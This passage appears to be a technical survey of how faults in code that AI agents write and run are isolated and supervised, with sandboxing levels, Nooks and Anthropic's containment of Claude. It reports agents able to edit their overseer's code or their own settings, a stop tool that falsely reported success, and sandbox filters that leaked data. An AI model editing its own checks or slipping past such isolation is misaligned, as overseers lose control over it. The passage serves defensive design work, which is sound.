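# Fault containment for code that AI agents write and run themselves

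## Agents that write their own code, and the vocabulary of faults

Fault containment is the practice of building a system so that a defect in one part does not cause failures in the others. Engineers developed it for telephone networks, aircraft and large servers, where some part was bound to fail and the rest had to keep working. Since about 2023, the parts of some systems have included programs that an AI system writes for itself, runs at once and sometimes keeps, without a programmer reading them first.

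Three ideas from the older field apply to these programs. Isolation puts code behind a boundary that it can cross only through permitted channels. Supervision means that a separate component, which does none of the work itself, monitors the working parts and follows a fixed policy when one stops. Restart returns the stopped part to a known good state. Supervision and restart work only if a program visibly stops when something goes wrong. If it keeps running and returns the wrong number, neither is triggered, and if it has already sent a payment, a restart can't undo it. So containing such code also requires checking its results, controlling its effects on the outside world and limiting what it can access.

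### Agents, harnesses and tools

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, the ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries the action out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, similarly describes agents as model inference coupled with executable logic that manages actions, keeps state and communicates with tools. The split matters for faults because a model by itself produces only text, so if a file disappears or a payment goes out, the harness ran something that caused it.

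A tool is a function that the model can call by name, with arguments. Developers normally write the tools in advance. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of 13 coding agents, found that 6 of them fix the whole tool set at the start of a session. If one of the fixed tools is a shell, which runs typed commands, the agent can still write a program to a file and run it, and the program then serves as a new tool. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CUAWright*, built a harness of about 3,000 lines around this ability, with terminal commands as the agent's only action.

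### Four forms of generated code

Generated code, meaning code that an agent writes and runs itself, comes in four forms that differ in how long they last. A defect remains as long as the code that contains it, so the longer the code lasts, the more chances the defect has to do harm and the more other things come to rely on the code.

The shortest-lived form of agent-written code is a script that runs once. OpenAI's tutorial *Build Your Own Code Interpreter* (February 2025) shows the pattern. One agent, with fixed tools, copies a table of traffic-accident data into a container, an isolated environment on the same machine. A second agent, which cannot reach the host's files, takes a question such as which factors contribute most to accidents, writes a Python script to answer it and runs the script in the container. The container has no network access and is limited to 64 processes and 64 megabytes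 of temporary storage. The agent writes the script for that one question, and nobody needs it afterwards. However, the container keeps running between questions, so a file left by one script can still be there when the next one runs.

In the second form the agent saves a function and calls it again later. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early case, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs with GPT-4. For each task GPT-4 writes a program, and the harness runs it in the game and adds the game's messages and any interpreter errors to the next prompt. A second instance of GPT-4 judges whether the program achieved the task. If it did, the harness saves the program in a skill library, indexed by a numerical encoding of its description. For later tasks, the harness retrieves the five most relevant programs as material for new ones. After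 four rounds without success the agent moves on to another task. The agent reached iron tools in an average of 21 prompting rounds with the library and 29 without it, and it reached diamond tools only with the library, in one run out of three. The most notable point for fault containment is that each program ran before anything judged it. The judge was also another instance of the model that wrote the program, and new skills could inherit defects from the old ones they built on.

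By October 2026, agents routinely saved the code they wrote. When Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 105 desktop tasks, the agent saved at least one program in 89 of them (84.8%). It saved 776 programs in total and used 192 of them (24.7%) more than once. To find medical records on a cluttered desktop in one task, it wrote a tool that combined all the image files into a single picture it could read. Most of the programs were closer to throwaway scripts than to a library, and the agent reused them within a task. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-agent as also working within a task, building its own search and editing utilities while it fixes a software issue.

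Some tools last much longer. InstrMCP, the system in *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026), connects agents to laboratory instruments and accepts new tools while it is running. Each tool is a Python function with direct access to the live instruments, and the server saves it to disk and reloads it after a restart. A code scanner and consent gates apply to these tools, as they do to the built-in ones. But if a defect gets past them, it will still be there after a restart.

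The third form is a process left running. Cloudflare's *Durable Objects in Dynamic Workers* (April 2026) contrasts single-use generated code with an AI-written application that has a user interface and its own database, and so needs something more durable. In Cloudflare's design, the platform's developer writes a supervisor that every request passes through, and the generated application runs under it with a separate database. The application cannot read the supervisor's data, and in the published example it has no network access.

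Other processes keep running with much less planning. In Docker's agent software, a job that reaches its time limit continues in the background, where jobs have the same access as the agent process, according to the documentation page *Background Jobs Tool*. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding-agent engine that also detaches a timed-out process instead of ending it. Stop commands may also fail. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used coding agents and found that in one, Claude Code, the stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list while the process kept running.

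The fourth form is a change to the agent's own harness. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave an agent its own Python codebase to edit. In each iteration, the best version so far reviewed the records of earlier versions, then chose and implemented an improvement, and the researchers scored the result on their benchmarks. Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in total, the share of problems solved rose from 17% to a best of 53% on a 50-question sample of SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. Progress was uneven, and the version before the best one solved only 27%.

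The agent could edit its overseer's code as freely as the rest of its code. The overseer, part of the starting version, was a model that ran alongside the agent, checked every 30 seconds for loops or drift from the task, and could cancel a run. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes new tools, which change what an agent can do within a given framework, from design changes, which alter the framework itself, including sandbox boundaries and permission rules. Ordinary products also come close to letting agents alter the framework. Li and colleagues found that all three of their coding agents could write to their own settings files in the most permissive mode, though they did not test whether the changed settings took effect.

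### Fault, error and failure

Programmers use "bug", "error" and "crash" loosely, but the field of dependable computing defines its terms more narrowly. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the standard definitions. A system's service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which that service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never cause a failure, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it.

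Suppose an agent pays a firm's invoices and writes a small function to read the amount due. The function deletes commas so that Python can read "1,250.00" as a number. It works on every invoice in the folder, and the agent saves it. The function already contains a dormant fault, which is its assumption that commas separate thousands. Two months later, a German supplier sends an invoice for "1.250,00". The function deletes the comma, leaving "1.25000", and stores the number 1.25. This stored value is the error, but the program keeps running and shows no message. When the function returns 1.25 to the payment script, the function fails, because a wrong value has crossed its interface. For the payment script, that wrong value is an external fault. The script has no defect of its own, but it pays the supplier €1.25 instead of €1,250. This underpayment is a failure of the whole system, and the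 supplier is the first to notice it.

If the invoice had read "1.250,00 EUR", the same function would have tried to convert "1.25000 EUR" to a number, and Python would have stopped the program with an error message. The defect would be the same but the consequences far milder, because whether a fault stops the program or lets it continue can depend on three letters in the input.

Avižienis and colleagues define correct service as doing what the system is for. A program that matches its written specification but produces an unacceptable result has therefore failed, and the fault lies in the specification. This matters more for agents than for most software, because the specification of a generated function may be only a sentence from someone's request and the model's interpretation of it. Lu and colleagues recorded misreading the task as the most frequent cause of failure for GPT-5.5, at 19.4%.

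The taxonomy covers both malicious and nonmalicious faults. It classifies faults from eight viewpoints, which would give 256 combinations, but the authors thought only 31 were likely. One viewpoint is the objective of whoever introduced the fault. Nonmalicious faults are mistakes and bad decisions. Malicious faults come from someone who wants to halt the service, get at confidential information or alter the system improperly. They include logic bombs planted during development, viruses that arrive during use and attempts to break in from outside.

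Generated code does not quite fit this part of the scheme, because the classification of human-made faults depends on people's intentions and here the author is a model. Adversarial code here means code that pursues an aim its operator would refuse, whether the aim came from an attacker or from the model. The definition does not require malice, which would be hard to establish in a model and makes little difference to the containment problem.

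### Six classes of fault, and what would notice them

For containment the most useful thing to know about a fault is whether anything outside the faulty code would register it.

| Class | What the code does | What outside the code would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stops | Whatever started it, since the operating system reports the end of a process and its exit code |
| Hang | Keeps running and gets nowhere | A clock with a time limit |
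| Resource exhaustion | Uses up memory, disk, processes or money | A limit, if somebody set one; otherwise the neighbouring programs, when they run short |
| Silent wrong value | Finishes normally with a wrong result | Nothing, unless something else has independent grounds for expecting a different answer |
| Unwanted outside effect | Changes something beyond the boundary, such as a bank balance or an inbox | The person or system affected, often late |
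| Adversarial behaviour | Any of the above, or nothing visible, in pursuit of an aim the operator would refuse | Only checks that the code cannot influence |

A crash fault, which stops the program, is the easy case, and harnesses are built around it. The engine in *Sema Code* sorts finished background tasks into successes and failures by exit code, the number a process returns when it ends. Zero conventionally means success, but it shows only that the program reached its end, and the invoice function would also have produced a zero.

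Detecting a hang requires a time limit, and most harnesses set one. Lu and colleagues cap desktop commands at 300 seconds. *SEARL* (2026), which trains agents that make their own tools, sets a default of 15 seconds. If the harness moves a timed-out job to the background, as Docker's design does, the hung job keeps running.

Resource limits are less consistent. OpenAI's tutorial container has several, but Li and colleagues found that none of their three coding agents exposed a memory limit, a policy for running out of memory or even a tool that reports memory use. This matters most for processes left running, because some faults build up slowly and rarely affect a script that runs for two seconds. Avižienis and colleagues call the result software aging and list leaked memory, unreleased file locks and accumulated rounding errors among its forms.

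Silent faults let the program continue with a wrong result or a wrong effect. The 2004 taxonomy uses "silent failure" to mean nearly the opposite, a failure that produces no output at all. Its nearest term is "unsignaled failure", in which the service is wrong and gives no warning. Some evidence suggests that capable agents now fail in this way. In the desktop tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed most often because its output looked right but lacked the necessary precision (19.0%), and next most often because it put correct content in the wrong place (10.5%). Neither problem would have shown up in an exit code. These figures describe whole tasks rather than single functions, so they are only a rough guide to the code itself.

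Outside effects are even harder to deal with, because they may be impossible to undo even once noticed. Lu and colleagues warn that their agent's changes to files and application state can be irreversible, and they leave sandboxing, validation and automatic rollback to future work. Even a perfect rollback of the agent's own machine would not recall an email it had already sent.

The other five classes describe what goes wrong, whereas adversarial behaviour describes why, so it can take the form of any of them. Adversarial code can also finish within the time limit, stay under the memory cap and return exit code zero.

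### What has to be trusted

Each way of noticing a fault depends on some other component working correctly. The components that must work correctly for containment to hold make up the trusted computing base. For OpenAI's one-off script, that includes at least the container software, the operating system underneath and the part of the harness that starts the container. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, so calling a component trusted does not mean it is reliable. They point out that a system that makes no provision for another system's failures is trusting it, whether or not anyone decided that it should. They also insist that fault-tolerance mechanisms need protection against their own faults.

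Ideally, such a base is small and fixed, but the four forms of generated code differ considerably in how far they allow this. Cloudflare's supervisor was written by a developer and stays outside the generated application. The robotics system described in *DexAgent* (2026) is a less clear case. Its evolving library holds both skills and verifiers, which are functions that accept or reject what a skill has produced. The verdict depends on what happens in a simulator, which gives it some independence, and a revised verifier is a fork that leaves the original intact. But the function that turns the simulation into a yes or a no comes from the same evolving library as the skill it checks. Self-editing harnesses can leave no fixed base at all. Lin and colleagues observe that a fully self-evolving agent has no immutable anchor, because the checking logic is as changeable as what it checks.

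### Code whose first test is live use

Fault-tolerant design developed around programs that are finished and tested before they are used. Avižienis and colleagues divide a system's life into a development phase, which ends once the system has passed its acceptance tests, and a use phase. They write that the faults left in large, complex software are mostly elusive ones, which need a rare combination of internal state and outside requests and are very hard to reproduce. If the program is returned to an earlier state and run again, that combination will probably not recur. Supervision trees, in which supervisors restart the parts beneath them, get much of their value from this. Restarting does not fix solid faults, which the same input triggers every time, and for these Avižienis and colleagues call for a second implementation with a separate design.

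Generated code may have almost no development phase. The agent in *SEARL* has a single tool that creates a function and executes it in the same call, and the system then filters out the tools whose creation failed. This filter prevents many crashes but does little to catch wrong values. Code with so little testing probably carries more solid faults than the software Avižienis and colleagues had in mind. The comma fault in the invoice function is solid because every German invoice will trigger it.

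Some builders do put a testing stage back in. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes an industrial system that handles alarms by following documented procedures. A tool-maker writes a function for each step ahead of time and validates it against labelled cases, and the live agent then calls the finished tools. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, supports this approach more generally, warning that a growing stock of unvalidated tools can make an agent more brittle. However, the alarm system still writes code on the spot when a tool is missing or fails, so its least tested code runs when something has already gone wrong.

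Much of fault tolerance also assumes that parts break unintentionally, which may not be true of code that an agent runs. An exit code is worth reading because a program that is merely broken is not designed to fake one. Restarting works because a bug is not designed to survive it, but an attacker's code in a tool library may be. A memory cap enforced by the operating system does not depend on this assumption, and it holds whatever the program is for, as long as the operating system is sound. Li and colleagues compared coding agents with operating systems and found that, of 116 textbook mechanisms, 11 carried over intact and 65 were missing, most of them protections. Their explanation is that agent builders treat the model as a cooperative component, while operating systems are built on the assumption that a running program may be hostile.

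## Isolation: what generated code still shares with everything else

No practical isolation boundary cuts a program off completely, because the program needs a processor and some way to return its answer. A fault can spread through anything the program shares with the outside, so listing what it still shares is the clearest way to describe a boundary.

Suppose the invoice agent described earlier writes a second function, which turns scanned invoices into text and never releases the memory it uses. The function works on ten scans, and the agent saves it. When run on a folder of ten thousand, it uses all the memory available to it. Whether the payment script keeps running depends on what it shares with the function.

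### Sharing a program

The simplest way to run a new function is to load it into a program that is already running, as one more task. The function then shares that program's memory, open files and permissions. A language such as Python turns many mistakes into exceptions, which the rest of the program can catch, so some crashes don't affect other tasks. The memory leak does affect them, because the operating system counts memory for the program as a whole. If the operating system ends the program because of the leak, the payment script ends too, along with the harness if it was running there. Where tasks take turns voluntarily, one that never yields control also halts the others.

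The programming language Erlang divides a program more strictly. An Erlang program consists of many small processes inside one virtual machine, which the operating system treats as a single program. Each process keeps its data in its own area of memory, called a heap. Processes communicate by sending messages. The virtual machine copies the contents, except for large blocks of binary data, which processes can share. According to Erlang/OTP's *Secure Coding Guidelines*, a crashing process affects others only in ways that the programmer has defined. An endless loop harms only the process that contains it.

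The same guidelines warn against running generated code in Erlang, even though it looks well suited to the job. Their threat model assumes that all loaded code is trusted. Erlang has no built-in sandbox, so any code loaded into the virtual machine has unrestricted access to the system, and a malicious module can crash the whole machine. Buggy code can do the same. Heap limits are off by default, so the scanning function could use enough memory to bring down every process. All processes also share a table of atoms, which are named constants. The virtual machine limits the number of atoms and never frees them, so a function that turns each invoice number into an atom would work for months and then might crash everything.

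The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *Sandboxing untrusted code* says more bluntly that Erlang's virtual machine cannot isolate untrusted processes at all. It advises developers never to evaluate untrusted text as Erlang or Elixir code, and to run outside code in a separate language runtime, such as Lua. A separate runtime does not always contain faults, however. *Security*, a documentation page for a library that runs Python inside the Erlang virtual machine, warns that a faulty C extension can still crash the machine and that nothing can cap the embedded code's memory or processor use. To set such limits, it recommends a separate operating-system process.

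Erlang/OTP's maintainers also tell developers to treat anything they do not fully trust as if it came from a malicious actor. Most generated code is well meant but probably buggy, and this advice has no separate category for it. Erlang's processes confine many accidental faults in such code, but the maintainers don't promise this.

### Sharing an operating system

An operating-system process has its own address space. The hardware translates every memory address the process uses and gives it no way to address another process's memory. For anything else, such as opening a file or sending data, the process must make a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel. If the scanning function runs as its own process and exhausts the machine's memory, the kernel kills a process to free some, usually the one responsible, so the payment script will probably survive.

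Address spaces protect only memory. An ordinary process has all the permissions of the user who started it, so it can delete that user's files, read their passwords and use the network. Much agent-written code probably runs with these permissions. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. The paper recruited respondents through personal contacts and university forums, and treats the result as anecdotal.

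Operating systems can also take permissions away from a process. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) builds a sandbox from Linux features that need no administrator rights. One, Landlock, restricts which files and network ports a process can use, and another, seccomp, filters its system calls. The kernel enforces fixed rules by itself. When a decision depends on something known only at run time, such as the destination of a connection, the kernel pauses the call and a supervising process decides. The sandbox enforced its rules correctly in all ten test cases and added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time.

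The supervising process adds up the memory that a program requests and ends the program if the total exceeds a limit. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for accidental over-allocation by "trusted-but-buggy code", but weaker than the kernel's limits against code designed to exhaust memory through obscure system calls. For hostile code from several customers on one machine, they recommend a small virtual machine.

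A container combines several kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the file system, the process list and the network, while control groups cap its memory, processor time and number of processes. With a memory cap, the scanning function would fail in its own container while the payment script kept running in another. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper about a competing virtualisation system, measured 0.57 seconds to start a Docker container. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, and Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for code to escape its container.

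### Sharing less of the kernel

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts another program between the code and the kernel. Its main component, Sentry, reimplements much of the Linux kernel as an ordinary program. The code's system calls go to Sentry, which handles most of them itself, and a second component, Gofer, passes file requests to the host. The code can still reach the host's kernel, but through a much narrower opening. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates this as weaker than a virtual machine, because the host still handles some calls.

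The extra layer slows down system calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in a healthcare setting, reports a slowdown of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40% for reading files in sequence. The delay hardly matters for these agents because they wait 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response. It would matter more for an agent that spends most of its time compiling software.

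In a hardware virtual machine, unlike Erlang's, a program called a hypervisor uses features of the processor to run a second operating system with its own kernel. If generated code crashes this guest kernel, the host keeps running. The guest and host still share the hypervisor, the physical hardware, any folders the host makes available, and emulated devices such as a virtual network card. Each emulated device is host software that accepts input from the guest, so each one adds a place where a defect could let code out.

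Firecracker, a small virtual machine system designed for short-lived cloud programs, emulates only a few devices. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker machine, partly because the host can then control exactly which channels the guest has. Kata Containers runs a more conventional container inside a lightweight virtual machine.

Kubernetes runs containers across many machines and lets an operator select gVisor or Kata for a particular workload. Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, adds a standard way to request an isolated environment for an agent's code, with pools of environments started in advance. Podala Narasimha's example uses gVisor, gives the code no credentials for the cluster, and limits it to one processor, one gigabyte of memory and half a gigabyte of temporary disk. The paper also recommends a new sandbox for every session, since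 a shared sandbox can carry contamination from one user to the next. It presents this as a design and reports no measurements of how well it works or what it costs.

Applications in separate virtual machines can still share parts of an operating system. *Nanvix* (Segarra, Penna and colleagues, 2026) splits each application's operating system between two virtual machines. A tiny one runs the application, and a larger one handles files and network traffic for all of the same customer's applications. A hypervisor separates different customers, but the designers rate the isolation between one customer's applications as comparable to a container's, because those applications share the larger machine. An agent's generated tools would normally all belong to one customer, so they would have this container-level isolation from each other.

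### WebAssembly and separate machines

WebAssembly, a compact code format first designed for web browsers, moves the isolation boundary into the runtime, the software that runs the code. The runtime gives each module a block of memory and confines the module's memory accesses to that block. A module can call only the functions that the host program supplies, so it cannot open a file unless the host supplies a function for doing so. The module can run in the same operating-system process as its host, in which case a defect in the runtime could expose everything that process can reach.

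WebAssembly modules start quickly. In tests in *Kirin* (2026), the slowest starts took about a fifth as long as Docker's. *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) found that the runtime Wasmtime started simple functions faster than Firecracker, but that its start-up time depended more on the code's complexity. The larger obstacle for agents is that someone must first compile a program and its libraries to WebAssembly. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, presents a prototype that avoids this by compiling an emulated PC to WebAssembly and running a complete Linux system inside it.

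A separate physical machine has its own processor, memory and disk. This removes side channels, through which one program infers another's data from the behaviour of hardware they share. Segarra and colleagues note that cloud providers cannot run different customers on closely linked processor cores because of this risk. The machine still has a network connection and any credentials placed on it, and these can undo much of the separation. In a standard Erlang cluster, for example, each connected machine has complete access to all the others, so an agent's code on a second machine is hardly better isolated than it would be on the first.

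### What each level stops and what it costs

The table applies when the operator has set whatever limits an isolation level offers. A boundary keeps a hang from spreading, but ending the hang requires a timer and something to stop the code when time runs out.

| Level | What the code still shares | Faults the boundary confines | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task in one program | Memory, permissions, the program itself | Crashes that the language turns into exceptions | Nothing separate to start |
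| Erlang process | The virtual machine and its permissions | Crashes, hangs, excessive heap use | Not included in these comparisons |
| Operating-system process | Kernel, files, network, the user's permissions | Crashes, hangs, some resource exhaustion | Segarra and colleagues: 3 ms to first response |
| Sandboxed process | Kernel, permitted files and addresses | The same, plus access to forbidden files and addresses | Wang and Zheng: 5 ms extra |
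| Container | Kernel, mounted folders | Crashes, hangs, resource exhaustion, changes to files outside | *Goldilocks Isolation*: 0.57 s to start |
| gVisor | Part of the host kernel, mounted folders | As for a container, plus many attacks on the host kernel | Segarra and colleagues: 161 ms to first response; *Goldilocks Isolation*: 0.68 s to start |
| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor, hardware, mounted folders | As for a container, plus crashes and takeovers of the guest kernel | Segarra and colleagues: Firecracker 1,055 ms to first response, 69 ms from a snapshot; *Goldilocks Isolation*: Firecracker 2.4 s, Kata 1.9 s to start |
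| WebAssembly | Runtime, host process | Crashes, stray memory access, hangs, resource exhaustion | *Kirin*: slowest starts about a fifth of Docker's |
| Separate machine | Network, any credentials stored there | All of the above, plus side channels | Not included in these comparisons |

Silent wrong values do not appear in any row of the table, because a result has to cross the boundary to be useful. A virtual machine would return the invoice function's €1.25 just as the function call did. Wang and Zheng make a similar point about chains of sandboxed programs, where the sandbox limits what each program can access but not the content it passes to the next. Outside effects depend on configuration. Blocking network access prevents code from sending email, but code that needs the network to do its job can send a wrong email from any level in the table.

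The timings are comparable only within a study. Segarra and colleagues measured the time from sending a request to a small web server that was not yet running to receiving its answer, including the time to set up a virtual network device. They report the median of 1,000 runs on one machine. Both studies found that gVisor started faster than Firecracker, by a factor of about 6.5 in one and 3.5 in the other. But gVisor's start times varied more, and its slowest 1% of starts took at least 1,186 milliseconds, slightly longer than Firecracker's slowest 1%. Once everything was running, Firecracker was faster than gVisor. A round trip took 121 microseconds with an ordinary process, 240 with Firecracker and 387 with gVisor.

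For code that uses large libraries, the isolation boundary may account for very little of the wait. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container that needed three common Python packages and had none of its files on the machine yet. It took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Restoring a snapshot (a saved copy of a running sandbox's memory) with one package already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. But the right snapshot is hard to prepare in advance. In 30.8% of 6,833 recorded agent sessions, the code imported new packages after the first turn, because the agent chose each step only after it had the results of the previous one.

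Restoring sandboxes from a snapshot saves time, but every sandbox restored from the same snapshot starts with the same memory. Segarra and colleagues write that different customers can safely share a snapshot only if it contains no customer's code and nothing that such code could have influenced. The operating system must also refresh its sources of randomness after each restore, or two sandboxes could generate the same keys.

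### Nooks: isolation against mistakes

Operating systems have long had a similar problem with device drivers, the software that controls hardware such as sound and network cards. Many drivers run inside the kernel even though the programmers who wrote them know it less well than its own developers do. *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2003) cited figures showing that drivers caused 85% of recently reported failures in Windows XP. The paper describes Nooks, a system built to isolate drivers and other extensions inside the Linux kernel.

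Nooks gives each extension its own page table, the map that determines which memory it can use. The extension can read all of the kernel's memory but write only to its own. When it calls a kernel function, a wrapper checks the arguments, gives the extension copies of kernel data to work on, and copies the data back afterwards. Nooks also records every kernel resource the extension holds. If the extension fails, for example by writing to forbidden memory, Nooks stops it, releases those resources and reloads it.

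The researchers tested five extensions: a sound driver, two network drivers, a file system and a web server that ran inside the kernel. A program altered single machine instructions to imitate common mistakes, such as uninitialised variables and inverted conditions. In each trial, it put five random errors into one extension, which the researchers then used for ordinary work, such as playing music or compiling software. They ran 400 trials per extension, then repeated all 2,000 with the same errors and Nooks switched on.

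Without Nooks, Linux crashed in 317 trials. With Nooks it crashed in four, all of them deadlocks. Nooks was less effective against failures that left the system running but stopped the extension from working properly, for instance when a network card could no longer send or receive. These fell from 512 to 212, which was still 53 times the number of remaining crashes. Nooks had no way to detect most of the 212, although it could have restarted the extension if something else had reported the problem.

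In 90% of the cases where Nooks restarted the file system, the restart left files or directories on the disk lost or corrupt. Writing all pending data to the disk first reduced this to 10%.

The slowdown depended on how often the code crossed the boundary. The sound driver crossed it about 150 times a second with no measurable slowdown, while the web server crossed it about 61,000 times a second and lost more than half its performance. Slow crossings are acceptable for a generated script that reads one file and returns one answer, but they may not be for a small tool that the harness calls thousands of times.

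Swift and colleagues summarised their aim as "Design for mistakes, not abuse." They assumed extensions might have bugs but would not be malicious. The extensions kept the kernel's full processor privileges, so a malicious one could replace its page table and remove the restriction. The researchers accepted this so that existing drivers could run almost unchanged. Seven of the eight extensions they isolated needed no changes, and the eighth needed 13 lines of changes.

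The 99% figure is good evidence that memory protection confines accidental corruption, but much weaker evidence about generated code, because the researchers injected low-level bugs into finished drivers. A model's typical mistake may be to misunderstand what the user wanted, and a function with that fault can run for years without accessing forbidden memory.

### Anthropic's three arrangements

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes how the company isolates Claude in three products. Each product uses a different level from the table, depending on what the agent needs to access and how much the user can be expected to understand.

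On claude.ai, the chat service, code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. The potential damage is small, but Claude can do only a limited range of work because it cannot access the user's own files. The container mainly protects Anthropic's servers from the code and customers from one another.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has to work on the developer's own machine. At first it asked for permission before every file change, command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as they received more. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and permission requests fell by 84%. Code in the sandbox can read files but can write only within the project's workspace, and by default it can't make network connections.

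This arrangement still depends on a process outside the sandbox to decide whether each command runs inside it. A misled model or a tired user can cause that process to run a command without protection. Anthropic also received three reports of vulnerabilities that let code from a project folder run before the user had agreed to trust that folder. The company fixed them by delaying all such processing until the user agrees.

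Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may not be able to judge whether a shell command is safe. It runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's computer, with its own Linux kernel. The user chooses a folder to share with the virtual machine and can make that folder read-only or forbid deletions. The code can see this folder and a settings folder but no other files on the host, and passwords stay outside the virtual machine. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work even if the code took full control of the virtual machine. Bugs can still affect everything in the shared folder, within the permissions the user has set.

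The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent, including its loop, inside a virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now respond to the user and help find the cause when the virtual machine fails. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections the code can use. However, the loop now runs on the user's computer without a virtual machine to contain its defects.

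Willison's prototypes separate the two in the same way, but for different reasons. The agent runs normally on the user's computer and sends its commands to a sandbox. Willison prefers this to running the agent inside the sandbox because the agent then cannot modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and because the boundary is easier to audit. This also avoids one of the problems of self-editing harnesses, as long as the sandbox cannot access the folder that contains the harness.

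Isolation also made Cowork harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. This software can detect the virtual machine only as a single process and cannot inspect its contents. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is no replacement for live monitoring. Software that watches for faults has the same limitation. A supervisor outside the virtual machine can detect that the machine has stopped, but it needs a purpose-built channel to detect that one program inside has hung.

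Anthropic reports that the standard components, including gVisor and the hypervisors, were dependable, but a network filter it wrote itself let data out through a permitted domain. This is a company's account of its own products, though it includes several failures. Willison (2026), in a note also titled *How we contain Claude across products*, praised the account's detail and complained that sandboxes rarely have documentation thorough enough for outsiders to know how far to trust them.

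### Checking code before it runs

Some systems check generated code before using it. The laboratory server described earlier scans new tools for dangerous operations, and the industrial alarm system tests its functions on labelled cases. Such checks let fewer faults into use, and Swift and colleagues regarded automated analysis of drivers as a useful complement to Nooks. But checking does not isolate the code. Once a function has passed, it can affect whatever it shares with the rest of the system, so a fault that the checker misses can do as much damage as it would have done unchecked.

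Checks also tend to look for particular kinds of fault. A check that searches for dangerous operations would pass the comma function, which contains none, and probably the leaking scanner function too. Adversarial code can deliberately avoid a check. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can inspect the commands a program starts and tighten its restrictions in response, but they warn that a program can rename a forbidden command or include its own version. They use the inspection as a warning signal and rely on the kernel's rules for containment.

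Before running a WebAssembly module, the runtime checks that every instruction follows the format's rules and rejects the module if one does not. The check is part of the isolation boundary because those rules let the runtime confine the module's memory access while the code runs. It does not assess whether the code is harmful or correct, so a module that misreads German invoices can still pass.

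## Supervision: who notices a crash and who decides what happens next

An isolation boundary can keep a crashed tool from bringing down its neighbours, but the tool stays down until something restarts it. In most programming languages, the code that called the tool has to deal with the crash through an error handler around the call. Erlang programs leave this to a supervisor, which is another Erlang process.

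*Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003), a doctoral thesis, explains the reasoning. It describes how Ericsson engineers developed Erlang for telephone equipment, whose programs were so large that some errors would survive any amount of testing. One product, the AXD301 switch, had over 1.7 million lines of Erlang.

When a computer loses power, its error handlers can't run, so a second computer has to detect the failure and respond. Armstrong wanted one mechanism for hardware and software faults, so he applied the same rule to programs. A process that can't do its job stops, and a different process handles the recovery. This keeps recovery code out of the working code. Recovery code is also much the same from one application to the next, so a programmer can write and test the recovery policy in advance, without knowing which tools the agent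 will write.

A spare computer can replace a broken one, but Armstrong pointed out in his message announcing *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* that a second copy of a faulty program fails for the same reason as the first. Restarting the original doesn't help either if the same input triggers the fault every time.

For the working code, Armstrong's slogan is "let it crash". The thesis gives the example of a function that translates the instruction "load" into 1 and "store" into 2, but whose specification doesn't mention "jump". Armstrong's rule is that the function should stop with an error when it receives "jump", rather than return a plausible number, since any number would be a guess. A supervisor can detect the resulting crash, whereas a wrong guess would go unnoticed. Under this rule, the invoice agent's function would have stopped at the unfamiliar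 "1.250,00" instead of returning 1.25. A function that caught every exception and returned zero would be worse, because it would hide all of its faults from the supervisor.

### Links and exit signals

A supervisor detects a crash through a link, which is a two-way connection between two Erlang processes. When one process ends, the virtual machine sends the other an exit signal that includes the reason. If the exit was abnormal, an ordinary process that receives the signal ends too. A supervisor has a setting that turns these signals into messages, so it survives and can respond. If the supervised process's machine fails, the Erlang system on the supervisor's machine generates the message, so hardware failures need no separate procedure.

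Links don't detect hangs, because a hung process has not ended. Armstrong's solution is to check requirements, such as a time limit, and raise an error when the code breaks one, which turns the hang into a crash.

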